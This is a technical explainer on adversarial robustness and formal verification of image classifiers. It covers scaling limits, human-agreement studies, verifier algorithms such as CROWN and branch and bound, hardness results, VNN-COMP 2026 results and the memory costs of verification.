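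Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict how far scale could go on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the formula

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

L is the penalty on test images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. In the full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

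The formula helped the team train a network with 79 million parameters that beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, using the same amount of computation. With more computation, the team reached the 73.7% record. But the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. This prediction extrapolates far from one architecture and one dataset, and a better training method could change it.

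### Where people fail too

The predicted limit might come from the test rather than from the networks. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. On average, the three were about 25 percentage points less accurate on these images than on the unaltered originals. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit.

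Using these answers and GPT-4's, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had turned one object into a recognisable picture of another. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. (The comparison with people is generous to them, because the attack was searching for images that fooled the network. It is also a very small study, and the participants were its authors.)

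Attacks may produce invalid images more often on CIFAR-10, which has small pictures and a perturbation limit of 8/255, than on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255. The CIFAR-10 rate of one in ten therefore cannot be assumed to hold for ImageNet.

Robust networks that agree with people on these images may still not recognize objects the way people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two robust ImageNet classifiers assigned different labels with high confidence, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers tested matched a person's choice about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it about 86% of the time.

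The two classifiers' average agreement with people had to be 50%, because they chose opposite labels for every picture and exactly one of them matched each answer. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that had no role in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. But the pictures were chosen because robust networks disagree on them, so the gap could be much smaller on everyday photographs.

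### Do small changes represent real attackers?

Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that few real attackers need to keep their changes too small to see. Someone trying to get a banned photograph past a filter can crop it, rotate it, write across it or simply take another one. The result doesn't have to stay within 4/255 of the original. Attackers also often don't know the network's weights.

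Robustness to one kind of change can also be a poor guide to robustness to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten leading CIFAR-10 defences against several kinds of perturbation ball and found an average gap of 23.5 points between the usual ℓ∞ result and the worst case over all of them. Croce and colleagues report that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 74.4% of images with heavy artificial fog, while three networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks scored 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1%. Adversarial training helps on average across all the corruptions in that benchmark, but a developer worried about fog would have chosen the wrong network by looking at robust accuracy.

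RobustBench defends the small-change test partly by pointing to its other uses. For example, robust networks can be better starting points for training on new tasks, and their internal features are often easier to interpret. The criticism also has a logical reply, which is that an attacker who can crop or repaint a picture can usually make tiny changes as well, so low robust accuracy indicates vulnerability to that stronger attacker too. High robust accuracy, however, does not show that a classifier would resist such an attacker.

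The small ball also has an exact definition, unlike "every picture that still looks like a dog". An attack can search a set without an exact definition, but a mathematical proof must specify exactly which images it covers.

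## How can a property of a network be proved?

A verifier is a program that searches for a proof of robustness. It treats the trained network as a fixed formula and computes what values the logits can take over the whole perturbation ball.

### Robustness as a formula

Let x₀ be a test image of class c, and let z_k(x) be the logit for class k. The classifier is locally robust around x₀ if

z_c(x) − z_k(x) > 0 for every class k ≠ c and every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

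*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) uses this definition. On ImageNet, 999 differences have to stay positive. The verifier computes a lower bound for each one, and if all 999 bounds are positive, this proves the property for that image. The bounds can be loose. If the smallest difference is 3, a lower bound of 0.01 is enough.

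The formula lets pixel values vary continuously, although image files store only 256 levels. A proof therefore covers more than the images that can occur, but a counterexample may have fractional pixel values that no ordinary image file can store.

Robustness is one case of a more general problem. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it with a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output:

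for every x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds

For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, engineers could write such rules from their knowledge of flying, for example that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. No such rule exists for photographs of dogs, so P usually describes a small ball around one labelled photograph, and the proof covers only the images in that ball.

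A verifier can prove the property, find a counterexample, or return "unknown". It is sound if whatever it proves is true (assuming exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate). Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves the property or finds a counterexample in every case.

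### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has one input and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1

The task is to prove that y is always below 0.6. A graph shows that y is 0 for negative x, rises with x until both reach 0.5, and then stays at 0.5. The maximum is 0.5, so the property holds. Nobody can draw such a graph for 150,528 inputs, so a verifier has to find the answer in other ways.

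Mixed-integer programming is an exact method. It optimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. Suppose a ReLU has input z, output a, and an input range from l (negative) to u (positive). A variable s records whether the ReLU is on (1) or off (0):

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·s, a ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

With s = 1, these constraints force a = z, and with s = 0 they force a = 0. The example has two such variables, so there are four combinations. One is impossible, because the second ReLU cannot be on while the first is off. The other three have maxima of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which proves the property. Solvers avoid trying every combination by first letting s take fractional values. This gives an easier problem whose maximum is at least as high as the true maximum. If it is low enough to prove the property, the solver can skip all the combinations that the easier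 problem covers.

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, searches for a counterexample instead, in this case an x with y ≥ 0.6. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. At first it ignores the link between each ReLU's input and output, so it might start with x = 0, a first output of 0.6 and a second output of 0. It then repairs the broken links. Raising x to 0.6 repairs the first link, but the second ReLU now has an input of 0.1, and correcting its output lowers y to 0.5. Further repairs push x up until it reaches its limit of 1.

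When repairs to one ReLU keep failing, Reluplex considers its two states separately. If the first ReLU is off, y cannot exceed 0. If it is on, y is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. In both cases y stays below 0.6, so there is no counterexample.

Both methods rely on the network being piecewise linear, but ConvNeXt uses GELU, which is a smooth curve. Li, Liu and colleagues bound such curves with step functions above and below. With fine enough steps, their method can prove any property that holds with some margin, but finer steps require more variables.

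### Which hardness results still stand?

Katz's team also showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, and Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later repaired flaws in the proof. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly. This problem is in NP because a computer given the state of every ReLU at a counterexample can quickly find a counterexample by linear programming. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

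The standard way to prove such hardness is to translate another hard problem into a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "A or B or not C". Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact translation with one input between 0 and 1 per variable and four ReLUs per clause. If k of a clause's three terms are true, three of the ReLUs together add k/3 to the output, and the fourth subtracts (k − 1)/3 when k is at least 1. A clause therefore adds 1/3 if it is satisfied and 0 otherwise. Rounding inputs that lie strictly between 0 and 1 never lowers the output.

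For a 3-SAT formula with m clauses, the network's maximum output is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most (m − 1)/3 otherwise. A complete verifier can decide whether the output can exceed m/3 − 1/6, so it can solve 3-SAT.

Soltanalian proved that, even after random noise is added to every weight, no exact verification method is fast on average for every starting network. The difficulty therefore doesn't depend on perfectly aligned weights. The result concerns the worst starting networks an opponent could design, so it doesn't show that trained image classifiers are usually hard to verify.

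All these results depend on unproved assumptions, and one of the assumptions has turned out to be false.

| Result | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No complete verifier runs in polynomial time on every ReLU network | P ≠ NP | open |
| Random noise in the weights does not change this | NP problems have no fast randomised algorithms | open |
| A small number of inputs does not make verification easy | FPT ≠ W[1] | open |
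| Going through every linear region is close to the best possible method | Exponential Time Hypothesis | refuted in October 2026 |

The last two results come from *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, by Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025). A linear region is a set of inputs over which the network is a single linear function. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units in each hidden layer has at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions. For two inputs, three layers and 100 units per hidden layer, this bound is about 100 million. Checking the regions one by one is a complete method, and the team showed that no method can do much better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds.

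The exponential time hypothesis states that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, and that Anthropic then released its own proof. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. The algorithms in both proofs take about 2^(n·log log n/√log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent, which is less than 2^(cn) for any fixed c > 0 once n is large enough.

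The bound on checking regions has lost its support, but nobody has shown that it is false. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, discusses a newer hypothesis that would rule out the fast algorithms the old one had excluded for finding cliques, which are groups of points in a graph that are all connected to each other. Froese and colleagues built their networks from clique problems, with the number of inputs proportional to the clique size, so the newer hypothesis would restore their bound for networks of fixed depth.

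*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. Combined with Soltanalian's translation, this hypothesis implies that no complete verifier can handle every network of N ReLUs in 2^(N^0.99) steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) also ruled out somewhat smaller savings in running time, but the difference hardly matters to anyone running a verifier.

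The new algorithms have no practical use for verifiers, because they only help on impossibly large problems. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that even an improved version of Anthropic's method beats the best existing ones on general 3-SAT only above about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. No algorithm in the broad class it studies can gain anything below about 2^6000 variables. OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination on inputs with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, according to *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026). By comparison, the image classifier VGG-16 has about 2^24 ReLUs.

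### Bounding the output instead of solving for it

Exact methods are too slow for most image classifiers, so modern verifiers start with bounds that are cheap and may be loose. Interval propagation carries a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the network. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it takes the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative one:

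upper = Σ_{w_j ≥ 0} w_j · upper_j + Σ_{w_j < 0} w_j · lower_j + b

The lower limit is calculated the opposite way, and a ReLU applies max(0, z) to both limits. In the example, the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.5. The upper limit on y is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, which is too high to prove that y is below 0.6. For y to reach 1, x would have to be 1 in the first ReLU and at most 0.5 in the second. Interval propagation includes this impossible case because it doesn't track that both ReLUs depend on the same x.

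CROWN, introduced by Huan Zhang and colleagues in 2018, keeps track of such connections by using straight lines instead of constant limits. If a ReLU's input range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the ReLU is stable and already linear over that range. If the range runs from a negative l to a positive u, the ReLU is unstable, and CROWN encloses its output between two lines:

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

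CROWN then works backwards from the output. For an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each one with a negative coefficient with its lower line. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. In the example, the first ReLU has the upper line (x + 1)/2 and the second has the lower line α(x − 0.5), so

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5)

CROWN sets α to 0 when the negative part of the range is longer than the positive part, and to 1 when it is shorter. The second ReLU's input runs from −1.5 to 0.5, so α is 0. The bound becomes (x + 1)/2, which reaches 1 at x = 1, so CROWN does no better here than intervals.

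Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for a better one and stop at any point without making the result unsound. α-CROWN searches by gradient descent, the method used to train networks, but it adjusts the slopes, not the weights. The upper bound on y is 1 − α/2 when α is below 0.5 and 1.5α when it is above. The best value is therefore α = 0.5, where the two x terms cancel and y ≤ 0.75 everywhere.

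For an image input, the final expression is a linear function of all the pixel values. Its maximum over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around the original image is its value at that image plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The verifier can therefore compute this maximum exactly without searching.

### Why looseness grows with depth

Interval propagation calculates the width of a unit's input range by multiplying the width of each input's range by the absolute value of its weight, then adding the results. If the absolute weights into every unit add up to 3, the ranges triple at each layer. Thirteen convolutional layers, as in VGG-16, would widen them about 1.6 million times, although ReLUs narrow some of the ranges. The network's actual outputs vary far less because positive and negative contributions partly cancel.

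CROWN retains many of these cancellations because it adds up the coefficients before taking the worst case. But each unstable ReLU introduces error. Its two bounding lines can't be tighter than the triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which has area u·|l|/2. Doubling the input range from [−1, 1] to [−2, 2] quadruples this area.

The errors compound from layer to layer. A loose range in one layer makes more ReLUs in the next layer look unstable and enlarges their triangles, which loosens the ranges after them. A larger ε has the same effect, starting at the first layer. A bound that is nearly exact for a shallow network or a tiny ball can therefore be useless for a deep network or a slightly bigger ball.

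### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

In the example, better slopes can't bring the bound lower than 0.75. At x = 0.5, the first ReLU's triangle allows an output of up to 0.75 and the second ReLU's output is exactly 0, which together give y = 0.75. A method that describes each ReLU separately, using only its input range, can't exclude this combination. A linear program that includes all three sides of every triangle also gives a bound of 0.75.

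Hadi Salman and colleagues called this the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. They showed that many existing verifiers that looked quite different all relaxed one neuron at a time, and that none could beat the best linear program of this kind. They then solved that program for networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using more than 22 years of processor time. The results closed little of the gap between the bounds that were already quick to compute and the exact answers. Optimising the same relaxation faster or more cleverly was therefore unlikely to help much.

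The barrier depends on how a network computes its function. The same y can also be written as

y = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x))

Here the inner ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the outer one between 0 and 0.5, so interval propagation alone gives an upper limit of 0.5. The two networks agree on every input, but the cheapest method proves the property for one of them and the best single-neuron relaxation fails on the other. (Certified training takes advantage of this by choosing weights that are easy to bound.)

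A network cannot always be rewritten in this way. Maximilian Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that single-neuron relaxations cannot exactly analyse any ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs. Relaxing several neurons together is more powerful, and in the example it would give the exact answer. But Yuhao Mao and colleagues showed that this method also cannot be exact for some networks, however well it describes any fixed number of neurons and layers. Analysing those networks exactly requires either adding specially designed ReLUs to the network or dividing up the set of inputs.

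### Branch and bound

Dividing the problem is the usual way past the barrier. Branch and bound works as follows:

1. Compute a bound for the whole ball, and stop if it proves the property.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and create two subproblems, one with it on and one with it off.
3. Compute a bound for each subproblem, and discard those where the property is proved.
4. Split the remaining ones again until none are left, a counterexample turns up, or the computer runs out of time or memory.

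In the example, splitting on the first ReLU separates negative from positive x. If x ≤ 0, both ReLUs are off and y = 0. If x ≥ 0, the first ReLU's output is exactly x, and setting α to 1 for the second ReLU gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. In both cases y is below 0.6, which proves the property.

With good linear bounds, the method is complete for ReLU networks, because a linear program gives the exact maximum once every ReLU has a fixed state. Interval bounds are too weak to make it complete. Even with both ReLUs in the example on, the first output ranges from 0.5 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.5, so the upper limit remains 1. Interval bounds work only if the verifier also splits the range of x into at least six pieces. That is easy with one input, but halving the range of each of 150,528 inputs once would produce 2^150,528 boxes.

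The choice of ReLU matters too. Suppose the verifier splits on the second one instead, and consider the half where it is off. There, y = ReLU(x), and the old upper line (x + 1)/2 still gives a bound of 1. It reaches that value at x = 1, which is outside this half, because the second ReLU is off only when x ≤ 0.5. β-CROWN uses this fact without recomputing all the earlier ranges. It adds a term that is never negative inside the half:

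y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + β(0.5 − x), with β ≥ 0

With β = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the bound falls from 1 to 0.75. A similar term lowers the bound for the other half from 1.5 to 0.75. The verifier optimises all the α and β values together. Since 0.75 is still above 0.6, the verifier would have to split again or recompute the range of x. Splitting on the first ReLU instead would have finished the proof at once. Verifiers therefore use considerable computation to estimate which split will help most.

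Cutting planes remove impossible combinations without creating subproblems. A cut is an extra linear inequality that holds for the real network but not for everything the relaxation allows. When x falls by 0.5, ReLU(x) falls by at most 0.5, so the two outputs a₁ and a₂ in the example satisfy

a₁ − a₂ ≤ 0.5

This excludes the combination of 0.75 and 0. In such a small network, the cut is the same as the property being proved. In a large network, a cut usually links a few interior units and improves the final bound only slightly, so the verifier needs many cuts.

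Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the winning program, α,β-CROWN, combines these techniques. It runs bound propagation on graphics processors, optimises the slopes, splits, and adds cuts. For smaller networks, it can also pass its ranges to a mixed-integer solver, whose encoding is tighter when l and u are close together.

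### What the methods cost

The table gives the upper bounds on y and the typical amount of computation needed for a larger network. In the last two rows, n is the number of unstable ReLUs.

| Method | Bound on y | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 1 | about two evaluations of the network | about twice that of one evaluation |
| CROWN | 1 | a backward pass for each unstable ReLU and each margin | coefficients linking pairs of layers |
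| α-CROWN | 0.75 | many repetitions of CROWN | also the slopes and their gradients |
| Branch and bound with β-CROWN | 0.5 | a round of bounding for each subproblem, up to about 2^n | also the list of open subproblems |
| Mixed-integer programming | 0.5 | up to about 2^n linear programs | all constraints and the search tree |

CROWN already takes much more computation than intervals. For L fully connected layers of n units each, an interval pass takes on the order of L·n² operations, while CROWN takes on the order of L²·n³ if it bounds every unit. With ten layers of 1,000 units, that is roughly 10 million operations for intervals and 100 billion for CROWN.

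Memory is often the tighter limit. VGG-16 has 150,528 inputs, and its last convolutional layer has 100,352 units. Storing a coefficient for every unit-input pair would take about 15 billion numbers, or 60 gigabytes at four bytes each. Verifiers use less memory by skipping stable units, taking advantage of the small patch each convolution covers, and processing units in batches, though batching takes longer.

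*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) tested the leading verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on ResNets for CIFAR-10. With 24 gigabytes of memory available, both handled networks of up to nine residual blocks but ran out of memory on deeper ones. A ResNet-50 has 16 blocks. The paper proposes cutting the network into parts, proving limits on the output of each part, and using those limits as the input range for the next. This saves memory, but separate limits on each value lose the connections between the values, as intervals do, so the method has to tighten the limits repeatedly.

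### Why the answer is so often "unknown"

A property can be true even when the bound is too loose to prove it. In the example, α-CROWN gives an upper bound of 0.75 on y, and an attack finds no y above 0.5. The true maximum could be anywhere between those values, so without splitting, the verifier has to return "unknown" for any limit in that range. On real classifiers, the gap between attack results and proven bounds is often wide.

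A complete method would eventually settle the question, but splitting soon takes too much computation. Suppose a verifier bounds 10,000 subproblems a second and has 3.6 minutes for each image, one of the time limits Ladner and colleagues give as an example. It can handle about 2.2 million subproblems, enough to try every on/off combination of 21 ReLUs. Forty ReLUs would take three and a half years. In practice, good bounds eliminate most combinations early. But if the smallest margin in the ball is close to zero, even small errors in the bound matter, and the verifier may have to split almost everything.

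Returning "unknown" is also the right choice for a program that people rely on for proofs. The competition's scoring reflects this, with 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown" and a penalty of 150 for a wrong answer. Guessing would raise the expected score only if more than 93.75% of the guesses were right.

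## How large a network can be verified today?

Verifiers can now prove some properties of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but they still fail to prove or disprove many properties of networks less than a thirtieth of its size. The size of the perturbation ball and the training method often matter more than the number of parameters.

### The yearly competition

The best public evidence on this question comes from VNN-COMP, a competition for verifiers that has run every year since 2020. *First three years of the international verification of neural networks competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes early rounds with networks for image classification, control, reinforcement learning and autonomous systems. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. For an image classifier, the property is usually local robustness around one test image.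 A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits normally total at most six hours.

The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Most entrants in 2026 chose one with a 24-gigabyte graphics processor. Proofs and valid counterexamples earn the same number of points. The highest total on each benchmark is scaled to 100, so a benchmark of 18 instances has as much weight as one of 1,080.

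According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won the main track in 2026 with 2,344 points out of 2,400, and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. Two researchers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

The entrants have some influence over the test. Tool teams vote on which benchmarks go into the main track, and they can propose their own. The α,β-CROWN team proposed both the CIFAR-100 and the TinyImageNet benchmarks. (TinyImageNet is a set of 64 × 64 pictures in 200 classes.)

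### Results on image classifiers

The table gives the best tool's result on five of the 2026 benchmarks. MetaRoom networks recognise objects in indoor scenes, and the traffic-sign networks have weights that are nearly all +1 or −1.

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Instances | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
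| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| MetaRoom | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

On VGG-16, where time limits averaged 20 minutes, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances, Vibecheck proved 16, and two other tools proved 15 each. On the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, tools had 100 seconds per image. Vibecheck settled the most TinyImageNet instances, with 178 to α,β-CROWN's 177.

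By 2025, the best tool had settled every instance of the 2022 VGG-16 benchmark. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN proved 17 instances and found a counterexample for one, while the next-best tool settled 15. The best results that year were 175 of 200 instances on TinyImageNet and 129 of 200 on CIFAR-100, the latter under a check that allowed counterexamples a small numerical tolerance.

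The sets of instances can change from year to year, because VNN-COMP asks proposers to generate them from a random seed. The VGG-16 set must have changed, since one instance had a counterexample in 2025 and none did in 2026. If the two CIFAR-100 sets were independent random samples, the rise from 64.5% to 80% would be about 3.5 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The rise on TinyImageNet, from 87.5% to 89%, is well within sampling error.

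### Why a high share of settled instances can mislead

The VGG-16 instances allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Ladner and colleagues do not report ε for these instances or how many of the 18 change only a few pixels, and the difficulty depends heavily on both. A 3 × 3 filter covers any one pixel from at most nine positions, so changing that pixel affects at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the 3.2 million units in the first layer, and at most 1,600 units in the second. All other units in those layers keep a fixed value, so the verifier does not need to bound them. When every pixel can change, nearly every unit in the network has a range of possible values.

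Each MetaRoom instance covers the images a camera would take if it moved or turned slightly. The competition report gives examples of a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre and a turn of 0.00025 degrees, which are far smaller than the shaking of a camera on a robot. Tools settled 99% of the MetaRoom instances.

The share of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet instances settled is not certified accuracy, because the proposers filtered the images before the competition. They removed images that plain CROWN could already prove robust, and kept only a small proportion of images with known adversarial examples, about 18% for CIFAR-100. The share can't be converted into certified accuracy without the number of images removed.

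Here is an invented example with two networks, each of which classifies 1,000 images correctly:

| | Removed as easy proofs | Left in benchmark | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsettled | Share settled | Share of the 1,000 proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 200 | 800 | 300 | 340 | 160 | 80% | 50% |
| Network B | 700 | 300 | 190 | 50 | 60 | 80% | 89% |

The verifier settles 80% of the benchmark for both networks, although B is robust on far more images.

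According to the competition report, CROWN was also used in training the CIFAR-100 networks. Networks trained with a verifier's bounds are easier to verify than ordinary ones, so the results may not carry over to a ResNet trained only for accuracy.

### Training networks to be provable

Adversarial training lowers the penalty on altered images that an attack finds, but the attack may miss the worst one. Certified training instead lowers a number that is guaranteed to be at least as high as the worst penalty in the ball. The simplest version gets this number from interval propagation. It takes the lower limit of the correct class's logit and the upper limits of all the others, and computes the usual penalty from them:

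L_IBP = −log( exp(lower_y) / ( exp(lower_y) + Σ_{k≠y} exp(upper_k) ) )

The earlier picture of a dog has logits of 5 for "dog", 3 for "wolf" and 1 for "cat", which give an ordinary penalty of 0.14. If interval propagation allows each logit to move by 1.5 in either direction, the pessimistic logits are 3.5, 4.5 and 2.5. The softmax value for "dog" is then 24%, and the penalty is 1.41. If training narrows the ranges to 0.5 in either direction, the pessimistic logits become 4.5, 3.5 and 1.5, and the penalty falls to 0.35. "Dog" now has the highest logit even in the worst case, so interval propagation alone proves the classifier robust around this picture.

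This penalty reduces accuracy. It discourages large weights even where their positive and negative contributions would cancel in the real network, because interval bounds don't account for that cancellation. Some of those weights may be needed to tell similar classes apart.

MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a compromise. It mixes the penalty on an attacked image with the interval penalty:

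L = (1 − w) · L_attack + w · L_IBP, with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1

The true worst penalty is between the two. A small w reduces accuracy less but leaves more work for the verifier afterwards, because intervals alone verify fewer images.

Ladner and colleagues give results for six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP. The verifier α,β-CROWN was run on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a small seven-layer design, and the wide version has more filters in each layer.

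| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

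The CIFAR-10 networks' accuracy on unaltered images falls by more than 26 points when the perturbation limit rises from 2/255 to 8/255. The best adversarially trained network on RobustBench is 93.7% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 73.7% accurate under attack at 8/255. It is much larger and was trained on many synthetic images, so certified training doesn't explain the whole gap. Its 73.7% is also only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, while the CNN-7's 35.49% is a lower bound.

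The unresolved images also affect comparisons between networks. At 2/255, the wide CNN-7 has a lower certified accuracy than the ordinary one, but if all the unresolved images turned out to be robust, its accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the ordinary network. The wide network may well be more robust but harder to verify.

Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks were unresolved after 1,000 seconds. Running those tasks alone would take one machine about 35 days. Konstantin Kaulen turned a sample of the tasks into a 2026 competition benchmark, deliberately including many slow and unresolved ones. Given an average of six minutes per instance, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 instances and Vibecheck settled 33.

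### Where the time goes

Finding a counterexample is usually quick. On TinyImageNet, α,β-CROWN typically found one in just over a second, while most of its proofs took between 20 and 40 seconds.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, gives some idea of what the extra time achieves. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without splitting the problem. On CIFAR-100 it found 33 counterexamples, as many as any tool, and on TinyImageNet it found 35 of the 39 that the best tool found. It proved nothing on either benchmark, partly because the proposers had removed the easy proofs. The remaining ones need more than a single round of bounding.

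Adding processors lets a verifier work on more subproblems at once, but the gain can be small. In the worst case, each additional ReLU that the verifier has to split doubles the number of subproblems. A thousand graphics processors could then split only about ten more ReLUs than one could in the same time.

### Where the memory goes

A graphics processor is efficient when it handles many subproblems in one pass. Each subproblem needs its own set of slopes (the α values that tighten the bounds), however, and these take up far more memory than the network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured this on a network for reading handwritten digits, whose weights occupy about 1.5 megabytes:

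| Subproblems per pass | Subproblems handled in ten rounds | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 6,236 | 212 MB |
| 4,096 | 49,888 | 1,537 MB |

The larger batch handled eight times as many subproblems in the same number of rounds and used about seven times as much memory. The weights made up less than 0.1% of the memory used. A verifier that runs short of memory therefore has to use smaller batches and takes longer.

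For VGG-16, storing one slope for each of the 13,555,712 ReLUs takes about 54 megabytes at four bytes each. Storing separate slopes for all 999 margins would take about 54 gigabytes, before any splitting, on a processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. A verifier can reduce the memory it needs by processing the margins in groups and storing slopes only for unstable ReLUs. Most ReLUs remain stable when only a few pixels change or when all pixels change by a tiny amount, which is probably why the VGG-16 instances fit on one processor.

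Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of spreading the work over two graphics processors. The first splits both the weights and CROWN's coefficients. It cut peak memory on a very wide network from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per processor. But to avoid constant communication between the processors, it uses interval propagation for some of the inner layers, so the bounds get looser with depth. On one version of the digit network, the bounds moved by up to 6 units with four layers and by nearly 800 with six. The bounds are still sound, but when they are off by hundreds of units they can't be used to prove a margin of a few units.

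The second method stores half of the weights on each processor and assembles each full layer just before using it. This gives the same bounds as a single processor. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide, fully connected networks when the verifier ran plain CROWN. It barely changed when the verifier also optimised slopes, because each processor still stores all of them. In branch and bound on the smaller CIFAR-100 ResNet, peak memory fell from 960 to 930 megabytes per processor. On the larger ResNet, which α-CROWN verified without splitting, it rose from 4,611 to 4,642 megabytes. The researchers conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes between processors as well.

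### How far away is an ImageNet classifier?

Attack benchmarks for ImageNet allow every pixel value to change by up to 4/255. With changes of that size, AutoAttack reduces an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to zero, so even a perfect verifier would return a certified accuracy of zero. The description of the VGG-16 benchmark suggests that its network also had ordinary training. If so, any instances that change the whole image must use an ε far below 4/255, because α,β-CROWN could hardly have proved them all otherwise.

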